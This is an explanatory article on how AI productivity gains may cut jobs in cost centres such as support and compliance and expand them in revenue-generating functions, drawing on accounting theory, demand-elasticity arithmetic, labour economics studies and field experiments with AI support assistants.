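# Cost centres and revenue centres: which jobs AI automation shrinks and which it expands

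## What cost centres and revenue centres are

In management accounting, which managers use to run a company, a cost centre is a unit that earns no revenue of its own, so the company judges it on what it spends. The company judges a revenue centre on the sales it brings in. Customer support, compliance and payroll are usually cost centres, while a regional sales team is usually a revenue centre.

Forecasters also use the distinction to predict how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment. When AI lets each worker produce more, a company can make the same output with fewer people, or keep its people and make more. A common forecast is that companies will cut staff in cost centres and produce more in revenue centres, so jobs in support and compliance will shrink while jobs in sales expand. Assessing this forecast requires some care with the labels, because accountants use them more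 narrowly than forecasters do.

### Types of responsibility centre

No head office can plan every department's work in detail. *Management Control Systems* (Drury, 2018) describes the usual solution, which is to divide the company into responsibility centres, each with a manager who is accountable for the unit's performance. The types of centre differ in which figures the manager is accountable for. A hypothetical kitchen appliance manufacturer might sort its functions, or kinds of work, as follows.

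| Function | Type of centre | What the manager answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Customer helpline | Cost centre | Spending, given the number of calls |
| Legal, compliance, human resources | Cost centre | Spending, against a budget that management sets |
| Sales team for the northern region | Revenue centre | Sales, and sometimes the cost of selling |
| Commercial dishwasher division | Profit centre | Revenue minus cost |
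| Overseas subsidiary | Investment centre | Profit, and the capital used to earn it |

The northern sales manager in this company may have to account for salaries and commissions, but not for the cost of making the dishwashers. The head of the dishwasher division is responsible for both revenue and costs, and usually has more freedom, for instance to set prices and choose suppliers.

*How to Design a "Fair" Control System* (Ballarín, 1977) explains the types in the reverse of the usual order, starting with the investment centre, whose manager is scored on costs, revenue and assets. Removing assets from the score gives a profit centre, and removing revenue as well gives a cost centre. On this account, a unit is a cost centre because whoever designed the budget left revenue out of its manager's score, and the unit may still affect revenue a good deal.

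Forecasters tend to use "revenue centre" more loosely, to mean any function whose output directly raises revenue, even if its manager isn't accountable for revenue. The looser definition is necessary because the forecast is meant to cover people such as software engineers, who build what the company sells but have no sales targets.

### Engineered and discretionary cost centres

The helpline and the legal department are both cost centres, but a manager controls them differently. In what Drury calls a standard cost centre, the company can measure output and specify how much input each unit should take. His examples from banking are departments that process cheques or loan applications. Ballarín calls costs of this kind engineered. A support queue fits this description well because the company knows how many customers made contact and roughly how many minutes each contact takes, so it can work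 out how many agents it needs.

A discretionary cost centre has no such ratio. Drury's examples are advertising and research and development, while OpenStax's *Describe the Types of Responsibility Centers* gives human resources and accounting. A manufacturer's legal department is another, since nobody can say how many hours of contract review prevent one lawsuit. Management sets a budget, then checks that the department kept to it and finished its assigned tasks. Managers learn little from these checks about whether the money did any good. Drury points out that an advertising department can stay within its budget and still have shown the wrong message to the wrong audience.

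Some functions produce work that is only partly measurable. A bank can count the client files its compliance staff check and set a standard time for each, but it has no comparable measure for the advice the same department gives on a new product.

When AI raises output per worker in an engineered cost centre, the cost per contact or per file soon falls. In a discretionary cost centre, the gain may not appear in the accounts at all. Lawyers who draft contracts twice as fast can use the time to review contracts they used to approve without review, and the department will spend as much as before. Its headcount falls only if management decides to cut the budget, and management has little basis for deciding how much to cut. So the forecast should hold more reliably for a support queue than for a legal department, if it holds for either.

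### The forecast

The forecast is that companies will use productivity gains to save money in cost centres and to grow in revenue centres. Employment would then fall in cost centres and rise in revenue centres.

Gartner, a research and advisory company, describes something similar in *Why Your Headcount Strategy Matters More Than AI Downsizing*, its guidance for executives. Where staff do the same work with AI assistance, Gartner expects headcount to fall by 0% to 3%. Where a company redesigns a whole process, it expects cuts of up to 10% in the typical case and up to 50% in exceptional ones, such as the highly automated contact centre. It also describes companies in technology, consulting and professional services that move people out of weak business lines or functions and into new sources of AI revenue. These ranges are Gartner's expectations, not measurements. They also differ from the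 forecast because they are based on how deeply a company reorganises the work, and the contact centre stands out because it is easy to automate and measure, not because it is a cost.

Survey evidence gives the forecast some initial support. In S&P Global's *AI impact on employment 2026*, UK businesses reported a net negative effect of AI on their workforces, with cuts in administration, customer service and finance. Italian businesses reported a net positive effect, and their new roles included marketing, graphic design, analyst and IT jobs. The UK cuts match the forecast. The Italian additions fit less well, because IT departments are ordinarily cost centres and it is unclear whether graphic designers belong in a cost centre or a revenue centre. The headline figures (minus 6 points for the UK, plus 9 for Italy) are net balances between firms that added staff and firms that cut staff, so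 they don't measure how many jobs were involved.

### Why budgeting leads there

Suppose the appliance maker's helpline handles 100,000 contacts a year at a standard cost of £5 each, giving it a budget of £500,000. An AI tool then lets each agent handle 25% more contacts. If we ignore the price of the tool and treat the whole cost as wages, each contact now costs £4. The number of contacts stays the same, because people ring when a dishwasher breaks, regardless of how many agents are free. The manager can therefore do the year's work for £400,000 with a fifth fewer agents. Accountants call the £100,000 difference between standard and actual cost a favourable variance, and it counts as good performance. Next year the company will probably reset the standard to £4, and a manager who keeps all the agents will then appear to overspend by £100,000.

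The budget does allow for growth that originates outside the cost centre. Drury gives the example of a department that has a budget of £100,000 for 20,000 units but produces 24,000 units for £105,000. Because the manager did not cause the extra volume, the company raises the budget to £120,000 before comparing it with actual spending, and so records £15,000 in the manager's favour instead of a £5,000 overspend. In the same way, if the appliance maker sells more dishwashers and contacts rise to 125,000, the helpline's budget at the new standard returns to £500,000 and every agent still has a job. The helpline's manager cannot bring about this growth and gets no credit for it.

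Suppose instead that AI raises the revenue from a ten-person sales team from £10 million to £12.5 million a year. A manager responsible for sales has no reason to lay off two people and return to £10 million. It may even be worth hiring an eleventh salesperson, who would now bring in £1.25 million a year rather than £1 million.

But this last step is weaker than it looks, because sales can grow without adding sales jobs, as they did when the team sold a quarter more with the same staff. Hiring an eleventh salesperson makes sense only if there are enough further customers to sell to. That depends partly on demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity wanted rises when the price falls by one per cent. And where the sales manager is also responsible for selling expenses, some of the pressure on the helpline applies to the sales team as well. Budgeting therefore gives a fairly direct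 argument that cost centres shrink, but for revenue centres it mostly explains why they would not shrink, rather than why they would grow.

According to Gartner, many executives face demands from their boards to save money by cutting headcount. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* adds that investors reward companies for announcing layoffs made possible by AI productivity, and that this is why technology chief executives describe their layoffs that way. A company's claim that AI replaced the workers it dismissed therefore calls for caution when there is no other evidence.

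### Objections to the label

The best-known objection comes from the management writer Peter Drucker, who coined the term "profit center" around 1945 and later called it one of his biggest mistakes. In *Managing for Results*, first published in 1964, Drucker (2006) wrote, "There are no profit centers within the business; there are only cost centers." He argued that the only certainty about any activity, whether engineering, selling, manufacturing or accounting, is that it takes effort and so incurs costs, and that whether the effort produces a result depends on someone outside the business, who in a market economy is the customer. In *Information for Strategy* (2017), an online reprint of a passage from a later book, he wrote more bluntly that the only profit centre is "a customer whose check hasn't bounced".

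If Drucker is right, a sales department has no special claim to be spared, because its calls and visits are costs like any others until somebody buys. But the Drucker Institute's *The Drucker Quote Library* also quotes him as saying that marketing and innovation produce results and all the rest are costs, which is close to the division the forecast relies on. His objection is also about where profit comes from, not how managers budget, and they may well cut support and spare sales even if the accounting behind that choice is naive. His argument does undermine the further inference that the jobs they cut were worth less to the company.

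That inference fails most clearly where a cost centre keeps customers from leaving. In an OpenStax teaching example, an invented department store's cleaning department overspends its December budget by $980, or 5.2%, because heavy snow required overtime, salt and extra mops at every entrance. Customers praised how safe the store was to enter, sales exceeded expectations, and management gave the cleaners part of the credit. The cost report alone shows only the overspend. Support is similar wherever customers can switch to a competitor, because an agent who fixes a billing error may save a subscription that will appear in another team's sales figures.

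Accountants have long known that judging a unit only on its costs can hurt the company. Drury wants cost centres to have measures of quality and timeliness alongside the financial ones, since poor or late work loses sales, and he warns that people concentrate on whatever the company measures. Ballarín says that cost cutting can be self-defeating if it makes a unit less able to compete. He gives the example of a container manufacturer that runs its factory as a cost centre, where the manager may resist a rush order for a good customer. He proposes making the factory responsible for profit and giving its manager authority over the production schedule so that the arrangement seems fair. A company could make support responsible for profit too. Whether a unit is a cost centre is therefore partly the company's choice, and changing it may also change what managers do with a productivity gain.

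The same work can also belong to a cost centre in one company and a revenue centre in another. A lawyer in a law firm brings in fees, but a lawyer with the same training who does the same drafting in a manufacturer's legal department is a cost. Support agents are a cost to the company whose customers they help, but they earn revenue for an outsourcing vendor that sells support to other companies. OpenStax suggests that an airline might run its reservations group as a revenue centre, although the staff there handle complaints as well as bookings. Harold Averkamp, in *What is a cost center?*, even lists sales and marketing among a manufacturer's cost centres. Someone making a forecast about one company's departments can settle the question by checking how that company keeps its books. The problem is more serious for forecasts about lawyers or support agents in general, because the occupation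 does not determine the label.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

"AI is replacing support staff" can mean that AI has taken over a task, that a company has cut a job, or that an occupation employs fewer people. One can happen without the others, but people often quote evidence for one as evidence for another.

A task is a piece of work, such as telling a customer where a parcel is. If ten helpline agents each spend 30% of their time on that question and an AI system takes it over completely, the system has automated a task and freed the equivalent of three agents. No job has gone yet, because every agent still has the other 70% of their work to do. The company might then cut three jobs, let all ten agents spend longer on difficult calls, or handle more calls without hiring.

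A job is a position at a particular employer, and it can disappear without anyone being dismissed. Gartner lists restrained hiring as a separate strategy, in which experienced staff use AI to do work that once needed junior colleagues, so the company leaves junior posts empty. A company can also redeploy its support agents to other work, perhaps in sales, so that support shrinks while total headcount stays the same.

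An occupation includes everyone who does a kind of work, whoever employs them. If the appliance maker cuts three agents and a vendor hires three to handle the same calls, employment in the occupation does not change. Employment can also fall while every well-known company reports a stable support team, if vendors cut agents after their contracts lapse.

*AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces* (Boston Consulting Group, 2026) builds this separation into its method. It assesses how much of the work AI could do, whether AI would do it in the worker's place or help the worker do it, and how far demand for the output could expand, rather than equating automatable tasks with lost jobs. Most other evidence covers only one level. A resolution rate, the share of customer contacts that an AI system closes without a human, measures tasks. A company's announcement that it has cut a support team is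 about jobs at one employer. Evidence about a whole occupation has to come from payroll records or official statistics covering many employers.

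## How a productivity gain can shrink one job and expand another

The appliance maker's helpline needed a fifth fewer agents only because cheaper support did not lead to more contacts. The effect of a productivity gain on a job therefore depends on how much more of the work people want once it costs less.

### The basic arithmetic

Suppose AI raises output per worker by a proportion g. If wages are the only cost and don't change, the cost of a unit of output falls to 1/(1 + g) of what it was. With g at 50%, a unit that cost £3 now costs £2. If the buyer gets the whole saving, the quantity wanted rises by a factor of (1 + g)^e, where e is the demand elasticity. But each unit now takes only 1/(1 + g) as much labour. Multiplying the two factors gives the change in headcount:

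(1 + g)^e × 1/(1 + g) = (1 + g)^(e − 1)

| Demand elasticity (e) | Headcount after a 25% gain | Headcount after a 50% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20% | −33% |
| 0.2 | −16% | −28% |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | +12% | +22% |

Headcount rises if demand is elastic (e above 1) and falls if it is inelastic (e below 1), whatever the size of the productivity gain. A larger gain makes the rise or fall larger. The worked examples below use a gain of 50%, which is on the high side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the usual gain in workplace experiments at 15% to 30%.

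When demand is elastic, whether headcount grows depends heavily on how much of the saving reaches buyers. If the company keeps half the saving as profit in the job with an elasticity of 1.5, its costs fall by a third but its price falls by only a sixth. Buyers then want 31% more instead of 84% more, and headcount falls by 12% instead of rising by 22%. The price also falls by only a sixth if the company passes on the whole saving but wages make up just half of the price.

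### Cotton, steel and cars

The economist James Bessen (2019) derives the same rule in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* and uses it to explain a puzzle in American manufacturing. Output per worker in cotton textiles, steel and cars rose for many decades, but employment in each industry first grew strongly and then collapsed. Broadwoven textiles, for example, employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011. A steady rise in productivity cannot by itself explain why employment changed direction.

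Bessen argues that demand became less elastic. His estimates of elasticity, which he calls very rough, fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. A 50% productivity gain would raise cotton employment by 58% at the 1810 elasticity but cut it by a third at the 1995 elasticity.

The change happened because people have many uses for cloth and value some far more than others. Bessen writes in *Automation and jobs* that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothes. When cloth became cheaper, people bought a second set, and later curtains and upholstery. Output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold over the century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more labour. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and further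 price cuts did little to increase sales.

If the pattern is general, elastic demand is a stage that a product passes through. A software company's customers may want much more software today but have enough in twenty years, and its engineers would then be in the position of the textile workers. Bessen limits his analysis of AI to ten or twenty years, partly for this reason.

His industries also differ from most cost centres in that consumers bought what the workers made. People who buy a dishwasher, for example, don't buy it for the helpline.

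### Why demand for internal functions is inelastic

Economists call the demand for support a derived demand, because it exists only as long as people buy the dishwashers. A formula that goes back to the economists Alfred Marshall and John Hicks gives its elasticity. In the form set out by Angrist (2024), in *Labor Demand*, a set of MIT lecture notes, it is

e = (1 − s)σ + sη

where s is the function's share of the product's total cost, σ (sigma) measures how easily the company can substitute between this function and its other inputs, and η (eta) is the demand elasticity of the final product. The formula describes the response to a change in wages, but a productivity gain works in much the same way, since it lowers the cost of getting a given amount of work done.

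The two terms represent two reasons a company might want more support when support gets cheaper. It might use support in place of something else, for instance by printing shorter manuals and letting confused customers ring, which is the (1 − s)σ term. Cheaper support might also lower the price of the dishwasher, so that the company sells more dishwashers and more of them break, which is the sη term.

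For the helpline, suppose support is 5% of total cost, σ is 0.2 because manuals are a poor replacement for agents, and η is 2. Then e = 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.29, and a 50% productivity gain cuts headcount by 25%. The gain makes support a third cheaper, but that lowers the cost of a dishwasher by less than 2%, which is too little to sell many more of them. With the other figures unchanged, the helpline would gain jobs only if η were above about 16.

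Now take a software company where engineers are half of total cost, σ is 0.5 and η is again 2. This gives e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25, and headcount rises by about 11%. Customers are as sensitive to price as the dishwasher buyers were, but engineers' wages are a large enough part of the price for the extra sales to outweigh the labour saved. The result is fairly fragile, because engineering jobs shrink too if η is below 1.5, and the actual value of η is unsettled. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) suggests several reasons why cheaper software could find new uses, but leaves whether total demand will grow more than proportionately as an open empirical question.

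The formula doesn't depend on whether a job is classed as a cost centre or a revenue centre. Support agents at an outsourcing vendor bring in revenue, and their wages might be 80% of the vendor's costs. A single vendor that cuts its price can win contracts from rivals and hire more agents, but vendors as a group can't expand this way because their clients' demand for support has an elasticity of only 0.29. With η at 0.29 and σ still at 0.2, e is about 0.27, almost the same as for the in-house helpline.

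A cost centre can also have elastic demand. Suppose a manufacturer's legal department is 1% of total cost, but cheaper in-house work can readily replace that of outside law firms, so that σ is 1.5. Then e is about 1.5 and the department grows by 23%, taking work from the law firms. Angrist notes that a small cost share makes demand less elastic only when η is greater than σ, as it was for the helpline but is not here.

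The worked figures are best read as rough estimates, because the formula assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, and the version used here also holds the prices of other inputs fixed. *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2006) corrects an error in Hicks's original derivation. With the correction, one of Marshall's four rules of derived demand does not always hold.

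### What a sales team does with the same gain

A sales team is hard to fit into this framework because its purpose is to change how much customers buy. A simple alternative is to let revenue be k·E^a, where E is selling effort (the number of salespeople times what each gets done) and k is a constant that reflects how good the market is. The exponent a is between 0 and 1, so extra effort always raises revenue, but with diminishing returns. With a at 0.2, doubling the effort raises revenue by 15%. For simplicity, this model leaves out the cost of making the goods.

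The company should hire until one more salesperson brings in just enough revenue to cover the wage. In this model, that happens when wages equal a fraction a of revenue, so with a at 0.2 the company spends 20% of revenue on its sales team. If AI raises each person's effort by 50%, the existing team brings in 8% more revenue, and its wages are now less than 20% of revenue. Hiring more salespeople then increases profit until headcount has risen by a factor of (1 + g)^(a/(1 − a)), where g is the proportional gain in effort. With g at 0.5, headcount rises by about 11%.

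The engineers also gained 11%. The two results match because the sales model is the basic formula with an elasticity of 1/(1 − a), which is 1.25 when a is 0.2. This elasticity is greater than 1 for every a between 0 and 1, so the model always predicts growth. Three of the model's assumptions are doubtful, so it may not describe real sales teams.

The model holds k fixed, but k depends on what competitors do. If every dishwasher company gives its salespeople the same tool and households buy no more dishwashers than before, the 50% increase in selling effort cancels out and each company's revenue stays the same. The best headcount is proportional to revenue, so it doesn't change either. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) derives a similar "Red Queen" effect for automation, in which each company expects to take market share from its rivals by automating, but the gains cancel when they all do it. The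 paper's model doesn't deal with selling, but the same logic applies wherever salespeople mostly compete for existing customers.

Buyers also have limited time. A purchasing manager who already gets more calls than she can answer won't buy more if the calls double. If the team already makes as many calls as buyers will take, extra calls add no sales, and the company can reach the same buyers with two-thirds of the staff. The sales team then loses as many jobs as a helpline with an elasticity of zero.

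The model also assumes that AI helps a salesperson sell. If AI finds the customer, makes the pitch and closes the deal, sales effort no longer depends on the number of salespeople, so the company may want far more selling done and still employ fewer salespeople.

### When AI does the work alone

The arithmetic so far applies when AI helps each worker produce more. In customer support, companies often use AI to handle some contacts from start to finish, which changes the arithmetic slightly.

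Suppose an AI system closes 40% of customer contacts without a human. The remaining 60% are likely to be harder, because the system dealt with the easy ones, so suppose they take agents 25% longer on average. Suppose also that contacts rise by 20%, perhaps because the company has grown or because customers find it easier to get in touch. The company then needs 0.6 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 0.90 times as many agents as before, a reduction of 10%.

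Contacts would have to rise by a third for headcount to stay level. If the system closed 70% of contacts, they would have to rise by 167%. Growth in the volume of work therefore protects jobs less as the resolution rate climbs, and if AI closes every contact, growth protects no jobs at all. Bessen acknowledges that demand stops affecting employment once machines have completely replaced the workers. He thought this would be rare, though he was writing in 2019, before chatbots could hold a conversation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he could largely attribute to automation.

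*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for the same positions. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounts for more of the lost jobs than dismissals do. The basic formula gives job growth at that elasticity, but it assumes every extra unit of output needs a person. In the simulation, displacement nearly vanishes only when the elasticity reaches 4 or more, because companies then create enough new positions to take on AI without replacing the people they have. The exact figures depend on how the model is set up, but the results suggest that an elasticity slightly above 1 does little to protect a job that AI can do by itself.

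### So-so automation

Cheaper support can also create jobs elsewhere in the company or the economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate two effects of automation. The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over a task. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour in the tasks people still do when automation makes production cheaper. The balance depends on how much money the machine saves. They therefore argue that the worrying technologies are the "so-so" ones, such as automated customer service, which are just good enough to replace workers but save little.

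So-so automation can shrink a cost centre without noticeably expanding anything else. Suppose an AI system at the dishwasher company takes over 40% of support contacts at 90% of what agents cost. This saves 4% of the support budget, or 0.2% of total cost, so with η at 2 the company sells about 0.4% more dishwashers. If the AI system were free, the saving would be 2% of total cost and sales would rise by about 4%. The helpline loses close to 40% of its agents in both cases. A 4% rise in sales means noticeably more work for the factory, and probably for the sales team, but a 0.4% rise means almost none.

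A company may have reasons to adopt such a system anyway. In *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it* (Brown), Daron Acemoglu points to US airlines, which face little competition and can leave customers to struggle with phone menus. The airline saves some money, while customers lose time. He also blames hype, and companies that accept poor results now to gather data for later. Acemoglu was talking about an older generation of phone systems, and a modern AI agent that resolves complaints well for a few pence would not be so-so. Whether a particular company's system is so-so depends on its costs and its customers' experience.

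Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year from 1947 to 1987, while new kinds of work increased it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and new work added only 0.35%. They infer these figures from changes in labour's share of each industry's income that wages and other input prices don't explain, so anything else that lowered labour's share could look like automation.

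Bessen doubts that the size of the productivity gain determines whether employment rises or falls. Productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling, so he concludes that demand made the difference. This is a good argument about those industries, but it is weaker for automated support, because his model covers machines that make workers more productive and leaves out those that replace them entirely.

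### Average exposure and uneven exposure

Most jobs are bundles of tasks, and AI rarely affects all of them equally. Two jobs in which AI could do 40% of the work might still differ in how that work is spread across tasks. AI might be moderately useful for every task in one job, while in the other it might take over two of five tasks entirely and be useless for the rest, so the worker could spend the freed time on the remaining three.

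Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, argue that employers will keep more people in jobs where AI takes over only a few tasks than in jobs where it affects nearly all of them. A customer service chatbot, for example, affects nearly everything an agent does, while a system that files expense reports frees people to get on with their main work. To test the idea, the researchers used US résumés and job postings to work out what each company was using AI for, then compared those uses with the tasks in each occupation. Companies that adopt AI tend to be growing already, which could hide job losses, so the researchers predicted each company's adoption from the number of AI specialists at the companies it usually hires from.

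An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's average AI exposure cut its share of the company's employment by about 14%. The same increase in how unevenly that exposure was spread across tasks raised the occupation's share by 8%. Companies that used AI also grew faster and hired more people overall, so the total effect on employment was small. The hardest-hit occupations were in business, finance and engineering, although engineering is commonly forecast to grow. But the data end in 2023 and mostly cover earlier kinds of AI, so they can't show how today's systems affect engineers.

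Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, applied the same two measures to 283,484 job adverts from the UK Civil Service. The Civil Service is a useful setting because most government departments don't sell what they produce, so cheaper work can't lead to more sales. In the second year after the release of ChatGPT, an increase of one standard deviation in average exposure was associated with about 10% fewer advertised posts. Uneven exposure was associated with more posts, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data don't show which departments used AI, and budget decisions unrelated to AI may have affected the same posts.

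They also found that a post's profession and grade together explained only 4% of the variation in exposure, while 65% was between tasks within the same post. If companies are similar, whether someone works in compliance or sales is a poor guide to how much of their work AI can do.

### Levie's and Foody's forecasts

The optimistic view of AI and jobs often relies on the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that as Britain used coal more efficiently, it burned more of it, because industry found so many more uses for it. In the basic formula, the elasticity was above 1.

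Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, applied this to office work in *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work*, an essay from December 2025. He argues that the important change is that AI makes the investment smaller, though people who discuss return on investment usually focus on the return. A ten-person firm that could never justify building its own software can now have a prototype in days. It can also review contracts and run marketing campaigns that it would otherwise have skipped. Levie expects demand in many areas of work to grow tenfold or a hundredfold. As a historical example, he says US marketing employment grew at least fivefold after the 1970s as better tools let small businesses advertise. He got that estimate from an AI system, and it doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the growth of the whole economy.

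He gives a more testable version in Platformer's *The best argument I’ve heard for why AI won't take your job*. He says a project that once needed 30 or 50 engineers now needs 5 or 10, so drug companies and manufacturers can afford projects they used to rule out. If those figures are right, each engineer gets five or six times as much done, and demand for engineers will rise only if the number of projects grows by more than that. A tenfold increase would be enough, but a threefold increase, though extraordinary by normal standards, would leave about half the engineers surplus.

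Jevons was also writing about coal, and burning more coal requires mining more, but doing more legal work does not necessarily require more lawyers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) says the paradox applies to jobs only if demand is sensitive to price and technology cannot easily replace the human part of the work. On the second condition, Levie argues that AI does the first 80% of a job and leaves the most valuable 20%, and that customers then ask for more, so some human work always remains. This may well be true of engineers and lawyers, but it is harder to believe of customer service agents who tell people where their parcels are. Levie lists round-the-clock support among the things small companies will now be able to afford, but many of them will presumably afford it by having AI answer.

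Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, divides jobs into those with elastic and inelastic demand. This fits the arithmetic better than Levie's general optimism, because it allows the same productivity gain to have opposite effects on different jobs. Foody told Fortune (2025) that AI would automate "maybe two-thirds of knowledge work". But in 20VC's *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility* (2026), he disputed that AI will displace labour and predicted that training AI agents would become a large category of work. Both statements can be true if enough new work appears, though the people who lost the old jobs may not get the new ones.

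Neither man has measured an elasticity, and both have a commercial interest in the answer. Box charges per user, so it benefits if office workers keep their jobs. Mercor's business is the training work that Foody expects to grow.

If they are right about growth, it may still take a while to show. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models companies that use AI both to cut the cost of existing production and to start new projects. In the model, both benefits become available on the same day, but the savings affect existing jobs immediately, while the new projects need time to develop before they employ people in production. Early job losses are therefore consistent with both Levie's forecast and gloomier ones, and a few years of data may not be enough to tell them apart.

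### BCG's demand test

The most detailed attempt to sort actual jobs by demand is BCG's 2026 model, which covers about 165 million US jobs in 1,500 roles. BCG, a consultancy, published the model with advice for chief executives and says it is not a forecast of unemployment. The model first excludes roles in which AI could do less than 40% of the work. It then applies two more tests, one on the use of AI and one on demand, to the remaining 43% of jobs.

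| BCG's category | Use of AI | Demand | Share of US jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Helps the worker | Can expand | 5% | Software engineers, many lawyers |
| Rebalanced | Helps the worker | Limited | 14% | Content marketers, academic researchers |
| Divergent | Replaces the worker | Can expand | 12% | Insurance sales agents, IT support technicians |
| Substituted | Replaces the worker | Limited | 12% | Call centre representatives, some financial analysts |
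| Enabled | Small part of the work | Not tested | 23% | Clinical assistants, lab technicians |
| Limited exposure | Very little | Not tested | 34% | Physicians, teachers |

The common forecast fits call centre representatives and software engineers, but not several other roles. BCG expects AI to replace much of what insurance sales agents do, including finding leads and preparing quotes, even as insurers sell more policies. It expects junior sales roles to decline and senior ones to last. Marketing brings in customers, but BCG treats the demand for content as limited by marketing budgets. Compliance and contract work are usually cost centres, yet BCG places many lawyers among the roles most likely to grow, partly because it thinks companies have more of this work than they can afford to do.

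BCG estimates that 10% to 15% of US jobs could disappear over four or five years. For the substituted roles, it multiplies the number of jobs by the share of the work that AI could do. For the divergent roles, it does the same calculation, then reduces the result by up to half to allow for growing demand. If AI could do 60% of a divergent role with 100,000 jobs, BCG counts between 30,000 and 60,000 as vulnerable. Under this method, growing demand for insurance can't save more than half of the automated jobs, however strongly demand responds to price. BCG doesn't explain why it set the limit at half.

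The measure of demand is also weaker than the categories suggest. BCG estimates price elasticity for whole industries by comparing changes in prices with changes in output, but these can move together for reasons unrelated to how buyers respond to a price cut. The elasticity for a function can also be very different from the elasticity for its industry, according to the derived-demand formula. A telephone company's engineers and call centre staff, for example, are assigned the same industry figure. BCG adds data on job openings, which may separate the two groups, but a high number of openings before AI arrived shows only that employers wanted more workers at the old level of productivity. They may not want more once each worker can do 50% more work.

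## Field experiments in customer support and online selling

How far AI shrinks or expands a job depends partly on how much it raises productivity, and field experiments are the best way to measure this. In these experiments, a company gives AI to some workers or customers but not others, then compares the results. In customer support, researchers mostly measure how long agents take to deal with a customer, which largely determines the cost of each contact. In online retail, they can measure sales directly.

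### An assistant for support agents

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023; final version 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a Fortune 500 software company. From late 2020, the company gave agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

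Two trainers had to introduce everyone to the tool in small online sessions, so agents on the same team got it in different months. This let the researchers compare each agent's work before and after, and use colleagues without the tool to adjust for busy periods such as tax season. Managers decided who went first, and the agents who got access were already better than the rest. The estimated gain fell from 24% to 15% when the researchers adjusted for differences between agents. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results.

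The 15% refers to issues resolved per hour, which rose by 0.30 from an average of 1.97. Chats shortened from 43 minutes to just over 39, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of issues resolved and customers' survey scores hardly changed. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. (The 2023 draft put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices at 34%.) Agents with the tool did as well after two months on the job as agents without it did after more than six. The most skilled agents got no faster overall, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

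Some of the improvement seems to have come from agents learning. When the software crashed, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before using it, although crashes were rare and the estimates are noisy. Customers also became more polite, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. Among agents with less than six months in the job, departures fell by about 40%, though the company may have favoured people it expected to stay when choosing who got the software.

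Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on headcount. Experiments of this kind are poorly suited to measuring it, because agents with and without the tool work for the same company and share its hiring plan. The researchers estimate that the company could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours, which is close to what the basic formula gives at a demand elasticity of zero. They add that better support might encourage people who now avoid it to get in touch, which would reduce the saving.

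A company could make a cut of that size without dismissing anyone. Turnover in contact centres is about 60% a year, according to industry estimates. At that rate, a company could cut its number of agents by 12% in under three months by not replacing those who left. It would take somewhat longer if the tool also made new agents more likely to stay.

### Assisted and autonomous support at Alibaba

The gain can be much smaller than 15%. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which gave an assistant to about half of 5,940 fairly new support agents for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, so it mostly helped at the start of a chat. Access to it cut the time taken to identify the problem by 7.9%, but that stage takes only about half a minute of a chat lasting nearly eight minutes.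 The whole chat became 1.1% shorter. Many agents rarely used the suggestions, and the researchers estimate that using them in every chat would have made chats about 4% shorter.

Customers gave slightly higher ratings but came back with the same problem just as often. As at the software company, the best agents did worse with the tool. Their ratings fell and more of their customers had to contact support again, possibly because the agents spent longer away from each chat while handling several at once.

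Later that year Alibaba tested a system that talks to the customer itself. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a trial with 647 workers. Of these, 302 supervised the system on standard problems and handled all other chats as usual. A worker could take over at any time, and monitoring software prompted a worker to step in when a chat was going badly. The researchers matched each chat to a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

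| What happened in the chat | Share of the AI's chats | Change in length | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished without help | 35% | −65% | −0.86 |
| Worker decided to step in | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI | 44% | +19% | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | −0.93 |

Customers whose chats the AI finished alone were no more likely to return with the same problem, so the AI apparently solved most of what a person would have solved. But they liked the service much less. Bringing in a person did little good once a customer was annoyed, and the workers who took over these chats put less effort into them.

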